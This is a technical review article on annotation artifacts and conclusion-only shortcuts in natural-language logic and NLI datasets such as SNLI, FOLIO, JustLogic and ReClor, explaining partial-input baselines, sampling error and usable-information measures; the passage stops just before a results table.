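# Annotation artifacts and conclusion-only shortcuts in natural-language logic datasets

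## Validity labels and what a conclusion alone can reveal

Natural-language logic datasets are collections of short arguments in ordinary sentences. Each argument is labeled according to whether its conclusion follows from its premises. Researchers use them to train models and to test how well language models reason. In many of these datasets, a program can guess the label better than chance from the conclusion alone. That ought to be rare, because whether a conclusion follows depends on the premises.

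One common cause is an annotation artifact, which is a pattern in the text that correlates with the label because of how someone wrote the dataset. A pattern left by a generating program is a construction artifact. A shortcut is a rule that predicts the label from such a pattern without checking whether the conclusion follows. For example, the rule "if the conclusion contains 'not', answer invalid" is a shortcut that works well on some datasets.

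### Validity and truth

An argument consists of premises, which it assumes, and a conclusion, which is judged against them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a valid argument as one whose form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. This definition doesn't require the premises or the conclusion to be true, so valid and invalid arguments can each have a true or false conclusion.

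| Premises | Conclusion | Argument | Conclusion in the real world |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cats are animals. Luna is a cat. | Luna is an animal. | valid | true |
| Every toaster is made of gold. Everything made of gold is a time machine. | Every toaster is a time machine. | valid | false |
| All dogs have fur. Some pets have fur. | Some pets are dogs. | invalid | true |
| Every basketball is round. The Earth is round. | The Earth is a basketball. | invalid | false |

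The argument about pets is the most likely to mislead. Its premises and conclusion are all true, but the premises would still be true in a world where every pet was a cat. Valdosta State University's *Deductions and Validity* gives a starker example, an argument that starts from Beijing being in China and concludes that Paris is in France. If Paris declared independence, the premises would stay true but the conclusion would become false.

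The examples about toasters and basketball come from the encyclopedia. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues, 2026) uses the cat and the dogs to explain a competition in which teams build systems that judge validity and ignore plausibility. The organisers' 960 English training arguments are split almost evenly among the four combinations of validity and plausibility, so a system that judged only whether a conclusion sounded true would do no better than chance on them.

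If an argument is valid and its premises are true, its conclusion must be true. The toaster argument can have a false conclusion only because at least one of its premises is false.

Logicians also disagree somewhat about how much the meanings of ordinary words should count towards validity. "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married" looks conclusive, but its bare form ("x is F, therefore x is not G") is not valid in general. Some logicians answer that the argument has an unstated premise, that all bachelors are unmarried. Dataset makers must likewise decide whether to include such background knowledge in the premises. *FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a collection of arguments by people trained in logic, does include it, for instance by stating that being located in a place is transitive. In natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a text entails,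 contradicts or leaves open a second sentence, the label usually depends on what an ordinary reader would accept.

### Two labels or three

The simplest scheme has two labels, valid and invalid, but many datasets have three. In *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a conclusion is "true" if the premises entail it, "false" if they entail its negation, and "uncertain" if they entail neither. NLI datasets call the same three cases entailment, contradiction and neutral. The names "true" and "false" are unfortunate because they describe a conclusion's relation to the premises, not to the world. In one of the paper's examples, the sentence "doors are solids" is factually true, but the correct answer in the dataset is "false".

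Reducing the three labels of entailment, contradiction and neutral to two loses information, and it can be done in more than one way. When the task is to judge validity, entailment becomes valid, and contradiction and neutral both become invalid. *Do Diagrams Help Large Language Models Reason?* (Ando and Mineshima, 2026) includes a syllogism (an argument with two premises about categories) with the premises "all animals are dogs" and "all robots are animals" and the conclusion "some robots are not dogs". The premises prove the opposite, that all robots are dogs, so the three-way label is contradiction. The two-way label is invalid, the same as for an argument whose premises have no bearing on its conclusion. Merging these cases hides a logical difference, since the negation of a contradicted conclusion is entailed, while the negation of a neutral one is still neutral.

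*Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) reports a two-way accuracy that counts only entailments and contradictions, so a model cannot raise its score by answering "neutral" more often.

The choice changes how strong a cue looks. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measure how far a word *w* gives away a label *l* by a simple proportion:

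p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

Here count(w) is how often the word occurs in conclusions, and count(w, l) is how often it occurs in conclusions with that label. In a hypothetical set of 300 conclusions, 100 for each label, "not" appears in 60 contradictions, 20 entailments and 20 neutrals. Of the conclusions with "not", 60% are contradictions, against 33% in the whole set. This 27-point gap changes with the label scheme, even if no sentence is reworded. If contradictions and neutrals are merged into one invalid label, 80% of the conclusions with "not" are invalid, against 67% of all conclusions, a gap of 13 points. If the neutrals are removed instead, 75% of those with "not" are contradictions, against 50% overall, a gap of 25 points.

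A closed-world assumption, which treats whatever the premises do not establish as false, gives another two-way scheme. A neutral conclusion such as "Gary is red" becomes false, while "Gary is not red" becomes true, so the label of a neutral conclusion depends on whether it contains a negation. ProofWriter, a large program-generated dataset of facts and rules, has both closed-world and open-world versions. Secondary descriptions of a dataset's labels are not always reliable. For example, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, list FOLIO as binary, although Schoelkopf and colleagues give it the labels True, False and Unknown.

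### One conclusion, several labels

One FOLIO story lists the six types of wild turkey, states that Tom is a wild turkey, and rules out five of the types for him. The conclusion "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" follows, so its label is True. Without the premise that Tom is not an Osceola wild turkey, he could be either type, and the same conclusion would be labeled Unknown.

Something similar is possible for nearly all conclusions, so Poliak and colleagues argue that interesting inference "should depend on both premise and hypothesis", where "hypothesis" means the conclusion. They allow that a system might use world knowledge to judge a conclusion alone, which would at least be a kind of language understanding, though not in the spirit of the task. They worry more about what they call statistical irregularities, where the system relies only on which words tend to go with which label.

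The exceptions are conclusions that are true or false by logic alone. "Elizabeth owns a Honda or she does not" is a tautology, so it follows from any premises. "Elizabeth owns a Honda and she does not" is a contradiction, so it follows only from inconsistent premises. If the premises are consistent, a reader can label either conclusion without seeing them, and doing so does not involve a shortcut.

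If a dataset paired every conclusion once with premises that support it and once with premises that do not, the conclusion alone would not help a model predict the label. In practice, dataset makers more often keep the premises and vary the conclusion. FOLIO, for example, has 1,430 distinct conclusions for 487 sets of premises. *LogicSkills* (2026) describes a benchmark that pairs each valid argument with five conclusions that do not follow from the same premises. These are designed to share the valid conclusion's subject matter and, where possible, its grammatical type. This arrangement defeats a model that reads only the premises, because the same premises occur with both labels. It offers much less protection against a model that reads only the conclusion. Such a model could still exploit the wording if valid conclusions across the whole collection tended to be, say, shorter or less often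 negative.

### How the datasets come about

FOLIO is one of the datasets written by people. Its annotators, who were computer science students and researchers, spent 980 hours on it. For 304 of the stories, they took topics from random Wikipedia pages. For the other 183, they started from templates that chain valid syllogisms together and replaced the abstract categories with real-life nouns and phrases. They wrote a logical formula for each sentence, and an inference engine (a program that derives what follows from a set of formulas) checked the labels. The large NLI datasets come from crowd workers and have no such formulas. For the Stanford dataset, SNLI, workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote one new sentence for each of the three labels. Poliak and colleagues call this kind of dataset elicited, and distinguish it from judged datasets, in which a program pairs the sentences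 before people label them. A worker who labels a finished pair cannot fit the wording of the conclusion to the label.

Language models now write datasets too. GPT-3 produced LogicBench, which covers 25 types of reasoning and uses yes/no labels. Chen and colleagues consider language models too unreliable to write deductive arguments because they fail to follow instructions and make invalid steps. A common remedy is to have the model write the prose and a prover (an inference engine) determine the label. ProverQA works this way, according to *Prove What You Can* (2026).

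For other datasets, a program builds the items from templates, and the label is either known from the construction or computed by a prover. In JustLogic, for example, the program picks a form for the conclusion and an argument form that supports it, such as modus ponens (if p then q; p; therefore q). It turns some of the premises into conclusions of further arguments until the proof is large enough. It then replaces the letters with sentences from a collection of about a million general statements and expresses the logical connections in stock phrases like "The claim that x holds true". The statement to judge is the proved conclusion for a "true" item, its negation for a "false" item, and a sentence on the same topic from outside the argument for an "uncertain" item.

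A prover greatly reduces wrong labels but doesn't remove cues, because it examines one argument at a time and cues are correlations across the whole dataset. Juran and colleagues translated ProofWriter's questions into their own logical system and re-derived all 11,376 of the True and False answers, so the labels are correct by that test. They also found that contradictions in ProofWriter mostly have a negated conclusion and entailments seldom do, so a model can answer many questions correctly by looking for the negation. In JustLogic, the structure of the argument likewise determines the label. Yet Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its "uncertain" conclusions less often contain one of the stock phrases, a difference that can be detected without reading the premises.

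### Training a validity scorer

Labels like these are convenient training data for a validity scorer, a model that scores how likely an argument, or a step in one, is to be valid. Shaikh and colleagues trained one for the competition by adding a small classifier to mDeBERTa, a multilingual model that turns text into numerical representations. The classifier outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. Because 960 arguments were too few, they used their own program to expand the English training data to 23,524. Juran and colleagues instead fine-tuned general language models on 3,000 examples and used the probability a model assigned to each label as the score.

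In the plainest version, training adjusts the model to reduce the average of

−log p(y | P, C)

over all examples, where P stands for the premises, C for the conclusion and y for the correct label. The quantity falls whenever the model gives the correct label more probability, whatever the reason. If C alone predicts y fairly well, a model can bring the average down a good deal while making no use of P, and the training objective does not separate that improvement from one that comes from checking the inference. A conclusion-only classifier, trained with the premises removed, shows how much of this easy improvement a dataset has to offer.

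### Where the correlations come from

Conclusions can become correlated with labels through their wording or their real-world truth. Writers who know the label before they write may choose different words for an entailment than for a contradiction, and SNLI workers could have done this. Truth can also predict the label. When the premises are true, any conclusion that validly follows from them is also true, so a plainly false conclusion must be invalid. Chen and colleagues also suspect that people who write arguments tend to make the label match the conclusion's real-world truth.

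Label-dependent construction can cause the same problem in generated datasets. If a program uses different routines to produce "true", "false" and "uncertain" conclusions, the conclusions may contain traces of the routine that produced them. Some of the correlation between conclusions and labels also comes from logic itself. "Tom is a turkey or a duck" follows from every set of premises that proves "Tom is a turkey", and from others besides, so a conclusion with "or" in it has more ways of being valid. A tautology is the extreme case, since it follows from any premises. Dataset makers can offset this logical correlation by choosing which arguments to include, but they can't remove it by improving the wording.

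## The conclusion-only test and how to read its result

The conclusion-only test measures how well a classifier can predict a dataset's labels without seeing the premises. It is one case of a general method that Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe for any dataset whose items have several parts. For arguments, the steps are:

1. Delete the premises from every item in the training split and the test split, leaving the conclusion and the label.
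2. Train a new classifier on the reduced training split.
3. Have it predict labels for the conclusions in the test split, which it has not seen before.
4. Compare its accuracy with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most frequent label.

The test requires a new classifier trained on conclusions alone. If a model trained on whole arguments scored poorly without the premises, the reason might only be that the input differed from its training data. Almost any text classifier will do, from one that counts words to a fine-tuned language model. Poliak and colleagues adapted an existing NLI model that turned each sentence into a vector, and passed only the conclusion's vector to the classifier.

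The test items must be held out of training because a large classifier can memorize the label of every conclusion it trains on. For datasets with no training split, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, recommend cross-validation, which involves dividing the test set into (typically) five parts, training on four, scoring the fifth, and repeating with a new classifier each time until every part has been scored. Conclusions written for the same premises are best kept in the same part, since they often share wording that a classifier could memorize.

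The majority baseline matters because a classifier can reach high accuracy just by giving every item the most frequent label. Poliak and colleagues' classifier did this on the Add-one RTE dataset and scored 85.27% without premises.

### What the gap over the baseline measures

A classifier that sees only the conclusion c must give c the same label every time, whatever premises came with it. Its best choice is the label that most often goes with c, which is correct with probability max_y P(y | c). Averaging over all conclusions gives the best possible conclusion-only accuracy:

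best accuracy = Σ_c P(c) · max_y P(y | c)

A classifier with no input has an accuracy of at most max_y P(y), the majority baseline. The best conclusion-only accuracy is never lower than this, because a classifier that sees the conclusion can ignore it and give the majority label. The gap between the two is the extra share of items that a classifier can get right by seeing the conclusion.

The probabilities in the formula describe the process that produces the dataset, and nobody knows them exactly. Counting examples in the dataset doesn't give a useful estimate, because most conclusions occur only once. Each would appear to determine its label, and the formula would give 100%. A trained classifier avoids this problem by learning from features that conclusions share, such as words. Apart from sampling error, its test accuracy is a lower bound on the best possible accuracy, so a better classifier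 may score higher. On SNLI, for example, Feng and colleagues' classifier reached 70.1% without premises, compared with 67.0% for an earlier, simpler one.

The gap can also miss a cue when the labels are unbalanced. In the earlier hypothetical set of 300 conclusions, 100 per label, "not" appears in 60 contradictions, 20 entailments and 20 neutrals. A classifier that uses only this cue does best by predicting contradiction when "not" is present and either of the other labels when it is absent. It gets 140 of the 300 right, or 47%, against a baseline of 33%. If contradiction and neutral are merged into one invalid label, 80% of the conclusions with "not" are invalid, compared with 60% of the others. The best guess is then "invalid" whether or not "not" appears, so the classifier only matches the majority baseline of 67%, even though the word is still correlated with the label. This can't happen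 with balanced labels, where the gap is zero only if every conclusion leaves all the labels equally likely.

### Three versions of the test

Researchers also use two other tests that withhold or replace the premises. They detect different things.

| Version | Procedure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Train on conclusions and labels, then test on new conclusions | Patterns in the conclusions that the classifier is able to learn | Correlations with real-world truth, if the classifier knows little about the world |
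| No-premise prompt test | Ask an already trained language model for the label, without the premises | Labels that match real-world truth; test items the model has memorized | Patterns specific to the dataset |
| Swapped premises | Give each conclusion another item's premises and score against the original label | Whether a particular model takes the label from the conclusion | Cues that this model has not learned; cues that depend on the original premises |

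A no-premise prompt test and a classifier can give very different results on the same dataset. For the prompt test, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 each JustLogic conclusion with the answer options and a few examples, and told it to use what it already knew. GPT-4 scored 33.7%, which is about chance. A classifier using weighted word counts scored 63.2% on the same dataset, against a majority baseline of 35.0%.

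GPT-4 has far more knowledge of the world than a word-count classifier, but that knowledge is little help in predicting JustLogic's labels. The shortage of stock phrases in the dataset's "uncertain" conclusions does help, but a model can learn about it only from labeled examples. The word-count classifier had several thousand of these, while GPT-4 had only the few in its prompt.

Brown and colleagues found the same difference in datasets of questions about images, where the image serves as the premises. Without images, a seven-billion-parameter language model scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. When they trained it by cross-validation on the text of the questions and answers, it gained 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. In VSI-Bench, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2, a pattern that a model could not infer from general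 knowledge.

The opposite happened on MMMU, a dataset of knowledge-intensive questions. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, but training the smaller model on the text improved it little or not at all, depending on the scoring rule. Brown and colleagues conclude that success on MMMU without images comes mostly from knowledge acquired in pretraining. Each test can miss what the other finds, so it makes sense to run both.

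A prompted model can also score below chance if the labels tend to contradict what is true in the world, whereas a trained classifier would learn the reversed pattern and score above chance. Chen and colleagues therefore count distance from chance in either direction. They define chance as one divided by the number of options, which understates the majority baseline whenever the labels are unbalanced. The difference is small on JustLogic (33.3% against 35.0%) but would be very large on a dataset like Add-one RTE. Their results also depend somewhat on the prompt, which originally said that the labels should be about equally frequent. Removing that instruction changed the distances from chance by up to 3.5 points, raising some and lowering others, so small differences between datasets on this test probably shouldn't be taken seriously.

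Chen and colleagues also swapped premises between JustLogic items. The correct answer for a conclusion with another item's premises is normally "uncertain", so a model that reasons correctly should score about 35.0% against the original labels, the share that were already "uncertain". Llama3-8B scored 36.95%, so there is little sign that it was taking the original labels from the conclusions. GPT-4o-mini answered "uncertain" every time, which is harder to interpret because it gives that answer for about two thirds of the items even with the right premises. The researchers had not trained either model on JustLogic's labels, so the result does not rule out cues in the dataset. Swapping is more informative for a model trained on the dataset's labels, such as a validity scorer. If that model still predicted the original labels well after the swap, it would have to be getting them from the conclusions.

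### Sampling error

A classifier that guesses among three equally frequent labels is right a third of the time on average, but not on every test set. If p is the probability of a correct guess and n is the number of items, the 95% half-width is

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 1/3 and n = 204, this is about 0.065, so guessing will score between about 27% and 40% on 95% of such test sets. The second version of FOLIO is roughly this size, with 203 validation items according to *LLM-ARC* (Kalyanpur, Saravanakumar and colleagues, 2024). If the labels are balanced, a conclusion-only score of 38% on a set of this size would be compatible with no cue.

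A small test set can also hide a real cue. If the classifier's true accuracy is 6.5 points above chance, then about half the time its score on 204 items will still fall inside the range expected from guessing. Halving the width of that range takes four times as many items. Its half-width is 2.9 points for JustLogic's 1,050 test items, and reducing it to one point would take about 8,500.

Cross-validation would also narrow the confidence interval. Pooling FOLIO's 1,001 training items with its 203 validation items and scoring each one once would reduce the half-width to about 2.7 points. The true uncertainty would be somewhat larger, because conclusions about the same story aren't independent and the classifiers share most of their training data.

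### Why a score at chance does not prove a dataset clean

Even with unlimited data, chance accuracy from a conclusion-only classifier would rule out only cues found in the conclusion alone. Feng and colleagues show this with two altered versions of SNLI. In the first, they made three copies of every item, one with each label, and replaced the premise in each copy with the name of its label. Every conclusion now occurs equally often with each label, so the best possible conclusion-only accuracy is exactly one third. But a model that sees the whole item can score 100% by reading the label in the premise.

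A classifier trained only on premises would expose that trick, so their second version hides the label from both. They added one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and another to the conclusion (B, D or F), and let the combination determine the label:

| | B in conclusion | D in conclusion | F in conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
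| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so neither code word predicts the label on its own, but the two together determine it. A model can therefore reach perfect accuracy without understanding either sentence.

These datasets are artificial, but Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real SNLI. Their classifier, based on the pretrained language model BERT, scored 88.28% with the full input and 70.10% with the conclusion alone. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised the conclusion-only score to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the items the conclusion-only version got wrong. In one of these, the conclusion is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The classifier correctly predicts contradiction, apparently because people in the training captions tend to smile at cameras.

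Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word looks useless to a human reader. "Useless" may be slightly too strong, since a camera is some evidence that a child is posing and not crying, but the camera clearly doesn't establish a contradiction. A test that removes the whole premise could not have detected this pattern. Logic datasets can have such cues too. In JustLogic, for instance, "uncertain" conclusions share far fewer words with their premises than other conclusions do.

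### Why a high score does not show that models ignore the premises

A high conclusion-only score shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a model trained on whole arguments takes it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes this distinction when it reviews such tests. In the SNLI experiment, the model with the full input might have used the shortcut for most items and the premises for the rest, or it might have compared the two sentences every time. Accuracies of 70% and 88% are consistent with either possibility.

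To find out which is true, researchers have to test the model itself. They usually use new examples where the cue points to the wrong label, or examples from writers who did not contribute to the training data. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) credits Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) with proposing counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the items, for this purpose.

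*Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of methods for finding weaknesses in NLI data, points out that the score also doesn't show which cue the classifier used. Cues from writing habits, world knowledge and logic call for different responses, so a researcher needs to know which items the classifier gets right and why.

### Usable information

Accuracy is a coarse measure here because it counts a conclusion that makes the correct label 51% likely the same as one that makes it 99% likely. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) uses a finer measure called usable information, which is the amount of information about the label, in bits, that a given family of models can extract from an input. Encrypting a text preserves its information in the ordinary mathematical sense, but a model that can't decrypt the text can't use that information.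 The measure is therefore relative to a model family V, such as all the models that fine-tuning BERT could produce.

To apply it to conclusions, a researcher fine-tunes two models. One, g′, receives the conclusions and their labels. The other, g, receives an empty string in place of each conclusion, so it can learn only how frequent the labels are. For a held-out item with conclusion c and correct label y, the pointwise information, or PVI, is

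PVI(c → y) = log₂ g′(y | c) − log₂ g(y)

Suppose g gives each of three labels a probability of 1/3. The item's PVI is then 1.4 bits if g′ gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, zero if it gives 1/3, and −1.7 bits if it gives 0.1. A negative value means that reading the conclusion made the prediction worse, either because the cue suggests the wrong label for this item or because the item is mislabeled.

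The average PVI over the held-out items estimates the usable information in the conclusions:

I_V(C → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | C)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that the family can reach without any input, and H_V(Y | C) is the lowest it can reach with the conclusion as input. The loss is −log₂ of the probability given to the correct label, which is the loss a validity scorer minimizes in training, measured in bits. Usable information is therefore how much a model can lower its loss by reading conclusions alone.

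Unlike accuracy, this measure also detects cues that never change the best guess. In the hypothetical set of 300 conclusions, when contradiction and neutral are merged, knowing whether "not" occurs gives about 0.03 bits of information about the label but doesn't improve accuracy. With all three labels, it gives about 0.11 bits.

Ethayarajh and colleagues measured how much information BERT can use from different parts of SNLI. Identifying one of three equally frequent labels takes 1.58 bits.

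| Input | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and conclusion | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 |
| Conclusion only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 |
| Premise only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 |

The conclusion alone provides nearly half of the information BERT can use from the whole item. The premise alone provides almost none, but adding it to the conclusion contributes roughly another 0.6 bits. The code-word dataset is the extreme case, where each part alone provides zero bits and the two together provide 1.58.

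PVI is computed for each item, so a researcher can rank items by conclusion-only PVI and inspect those whose labels are easiest to predict from the conclusion alone. The ranking is more reliable when the input contains a lot of information about the label. PVI values from different models had correlations above 0.80 on SNLI with the full input, but between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA, a dataset of grammaticality judgments with less usable information. If a conclusion-only cue is weak, much of the ranking may therefore be noise.

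The estimate can also be far from the true value when the dataset is small. It is more sensitive to overfitting than accuracy is. After ten rounds of training on SNLI, the estimates were at their lowest while test accuracy had dropped only slightly, because the models became less certain of the correct labels long before they began choosing wrong ones. On a dataset as small as FOLIO, an estimate near zero could result from training the classifier for too long, even if the conclusions do contain a cue.

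## Wording habits of people and language models who write to a given label

For SNLI, crowd workers had to write one sentence that was definitely true given a photo caption, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true. People who write to a given label tend to settle on a few routines for each label, and each routine has its own vocabulary.

A routine doesn't have to be common to be revealing. When the three labels are equally frequent, the share of conclusions with word *w* that have label *l* is

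p(l | w) = p(w | l) / Σ_l′ p(w | l′)

Here p(w | l) is how often writers use the word when they write to label *l*. Suppose they use "asleep" in 3% of contradictions, 0.3% of entailments and 0.3% of neutrals. A conclusion containing "asleep" is a contradiction with probability 3/3.6, or 83%. But the word occurs in only 1.2% of all conclusions, so a classifier that uses it gains just 0.6 points of accuracy over guessing. High conclusion-only accuracy requires either a great many habits like this, which crowd workers seem to have, or a few very widespread ones, which language models seem to have.

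### The routines of crowd workers

The idea of testing NLI data without premises goes back mainly to two papers from 2018. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examined SNLI and its successor MultiNLI, which takes its premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other genres. Poliak and colleagues (2018) compared ten datasets. Other researchers had already used a similar approach on a task that asks which of two endings belongs to a short story. Their classifier ignored the story, looked only at the style of the endings, and achieved the best score of the time.

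Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier based on words and pairs of neighboring words, to predict labels from conclusions alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% for genres in the training data and 52.3% for other genres, against baselines of about 35%. The small drop suggests that most of the patterns it learned come from the writing task rather than the subject matter.

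To find which words the classifier could be using, they ranked words by pointwise mutual information, log(p(l | w) / p(l)) for a word w and a label l. They added 100 to every count to keep rare words from ranking high by chance. The table shows the routines they inferred from the ranking, with the example SNLI's instructions gave workers for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field."

| Label | Routine | Typical words | Example in the instructions |
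|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Replace a specific word with a general one; make numbers vague; leave out gender | animal, instrument, outdoors, least | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | Add a purpose, a cause or a descriptive detail | tall, sad, favorite, because | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | Negate something, or name an activity that rules out the one in the caption | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

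The example probably encouraged some of these habits. It turns dogs into "animals", drops their number, describes the scene as "outdoors" and adds a purpose, and workers did the same with other captions. The word "cat" signals contradiction more by accident, because many of the photographs show dogs.

The five words that most strongly indicate contradiction in SNLI each appear in at most 3.2% of contradictions, and together they cover at most 6.2%. The classifier's 33-point gain must therefore come from many small wording habits, as Gururangan and colleagues also conclude.

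Length is another cue. The median neutral conclusion in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer, presumably because a neutral sentence adds something to the caption and an entailment often leaves something out. 8.8% of entailments use only words already in the caption, compared with 0.2% of neutrals and contradictions. A conclusion-only classifier can't detect this overlap directly, but it can use the shorter sentence length.

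Gururangan and colleagues then called test items Easy if their conclusion-only classifier got them right and Hard if it got them wrong. They ran three NLI models that read both sentences, and the best scored 93.4% on SNLI's Easy items and 72.7% on its Hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap supports this, although Easy items may also be simpler in other respects. But a model that gave the same answers as the conclusion-only classifier would score zero on the Hard items, so the 72.7% score also shows that the best model made considerable use of the premises.

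### Conclusions that nobody wrote to a label

If writing to a label causes the problem, datasets made in other ways should have much less of it. Poliak and colleagues' comparison is a rough test of this. Besides elicited and judged datasets, they included recast ones, in which a program turned annotations for another language task into premises and conclusions. The scores below are test-set accuracies in percent, except for MultiNLI, whose scores come from the development set.

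| Dataset | Origin of the conclusions | Items | Majority baseline | Conclusion only | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them to a label | 550,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 | 34.7 |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them to a label | 425,000 | 35.5 | 55.5 | 20.1 |
| SPR | Templates filled in from annotated events | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 | 21.1 |
| FN+ | The premise with one word replaced | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 | 3.6 |
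| JOCI | Programs generated them | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 | 5.4 |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers turned into statements | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 | 6.5 |
| SICK | Rules applied to existing sentences | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 0 |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 0 |
| Add-one RTE | The premise with an adjective added or removed | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 0 |
| DPR | The premise with its pronoun replaced | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |

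The two datasets with label-directed writers show gains of 35 and 20 points. Seven of the other eight show gains of 6.5 points or less. This fits the explanation, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because the four datasets with no gain are also the four smallest. A classifier trained on a few thousand items can easily miss a cue that it would find in half a million. FN+ is better evidence because it has about 150,000 items and still shows a gain of only 3.6 points.

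The words also support the explanation. Poliak and colleagues listed the ten most frequent give-away words for each label in SNLI and in MPE, whose conclusions likewise come from photo captions. Every word on the SNLI lists goes with one label at least 81% of the time, whereas only two of the 30 on the MPE lists exceed 70%. Of the ten contradiction words in SNLI, three are about sleeping ("sleeping", "asleep", "sleeps") and four are about absence ("Nobody", "no", "alone", "empty"). A worker can contradict almost any caption of people doing something by writing that they are asleep or absent.

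SPR is the exception. Its conclusions are sentences like "Mr. Falls was sentient" or "The campaign was sentient", and the classifier learned which kinds of nouns refer to people, a cue that has nothing to do with writers. It scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published model that also used the premises. In FN+, the cue was broken grammar. Replacing a word with a wrong one can produce a sentence like "That is the way the system creations", and such items are mostly not entailed. Of 50 conclusions that the classifier correctly labeled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it correctly labeled as not entailed.

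Poliak and colleagues emphasize relative gains in accuracy over the baseline, which are 101% on SNLI and 32% on SPR. The same improvement in accuracy produces a larger relative gain when the baseline is low. The conclusion-only classifier removes 53% of the baseline's errors on SNLI, 31% on MultiNLI and 61% on SPR. Writing to a label therefore reliably creates a strong cue, but a dataset can acquire an equally strong one without it.

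### Exam options written by experts

Examiners, unlike SNLI's workers, have a particular reason to hide the label, because a test is useless if candidates can spot the right answer without reading the passage. *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) collects 6,138 logical reasoning questions, mostly from the GMAT and LSAT, two American admission tests for graduate study. Each has a passage, a question and four answer options. Only 4.6% of the test questions ask what follows logically from the passage. The rest ask for something else, such as a hidden assumption, a flaw, or a fact that would weaken the argument. Most of the options are therefore not conclusions in the strict sense, but their writers knew which one was meant to be right.

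The researchers trained five language models on the answer options alone, four times each with different random seeds. Average accuracy on the 1,000 test questions was between 41.7% and 43.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. They then marked a question as easy if at least one model answered it correctly in all four runs. Each model contributed between 200 and 245 questions, and the combined easy set had 440.

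Yu and colleagues argue that luck can explain very few of these questions, because four correct guesses in a row have a probability of 0.25⁴, or 0.39%, which is about four questions per model. That calculation assumes that the runs guess independently. Runs of one model share their training data and pretrained weights, so they may all be correct by chance more often than this, and combining five models adds together the lucky guesses from each. The number of questions solved from a cue can also be estimated from accuracy. If a model solves a share *s* of the questions from a cue and guesses the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/4. An accuracy of 43% gives s = 24%, or about 240 questions, which is close to the counts for individual models. The total of 440 could be right if different models use different cues, but it is probably somewhat too high.

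The options in the easy questions contain cues that other models can also use. Yu and colleagues trained larger versions of three of the models on the options alone. These larger versions, which had not been used to select the easy questions, scored between 66% and 70% on them and between 21% and 25% on the others. Adding the passage and question raised the larger RoBERTa model's score from 69.5% to 75.5% on the easy questions and from 22.5% to 40.0% on the others, so reading them helped more on the questions that were hard to answer from the options alone.

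Graduate students scored 57.1% on the easy set and 67.2% on the remaining questions. They answered only 100 questions in total, so the ten-point difference could well be chance, but there is no sign that the easy set just contains simpler questions.

Which cues the models used is less clear. Right options are slightly longer than wrong ones, averaging 23.1 tokens against 21.8. A few words, such as "motive", appear more often in right options, but "motive" occurs only 23 times in the training data. fastText, which relies on words and word pairs, reached only 30.8% even when it also had the passage and question. The pretrained models must therefore be relying mostly on something that word counts don't capture. It might be how plausible or how carefully qualified an option sounds, though Yu and colleagues don't test this.

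A model can also compare the four options with one another, which it can't do when a dataset presents conclusions one at a time. The 18-point gain on ReClor therefore isn't directly comparable with the 35-point gain on SNLI. Still, the ReClor gain shows that even expert writers with an incentive to hide the answer leave cues to it.

### SNLI rewritten by language models

Language models are a cheaper source of conclusions than crowd workers or examiners. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) studied what happens when language models replace SNLI's crowd workers. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B the same instructions the workers had received, along with a third of SNLI's training captions and all of its development captions. Each model produced 133,629 training pairs and 6,525 evaluation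 pairs. The models' conclusions shared few words with the human conclusions for the same caption and label, so they were not copies of SNLI.

The researchers then trained BERT on the conclusions from each source and tested it on the conclusions from all four. The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing would give about 33%.

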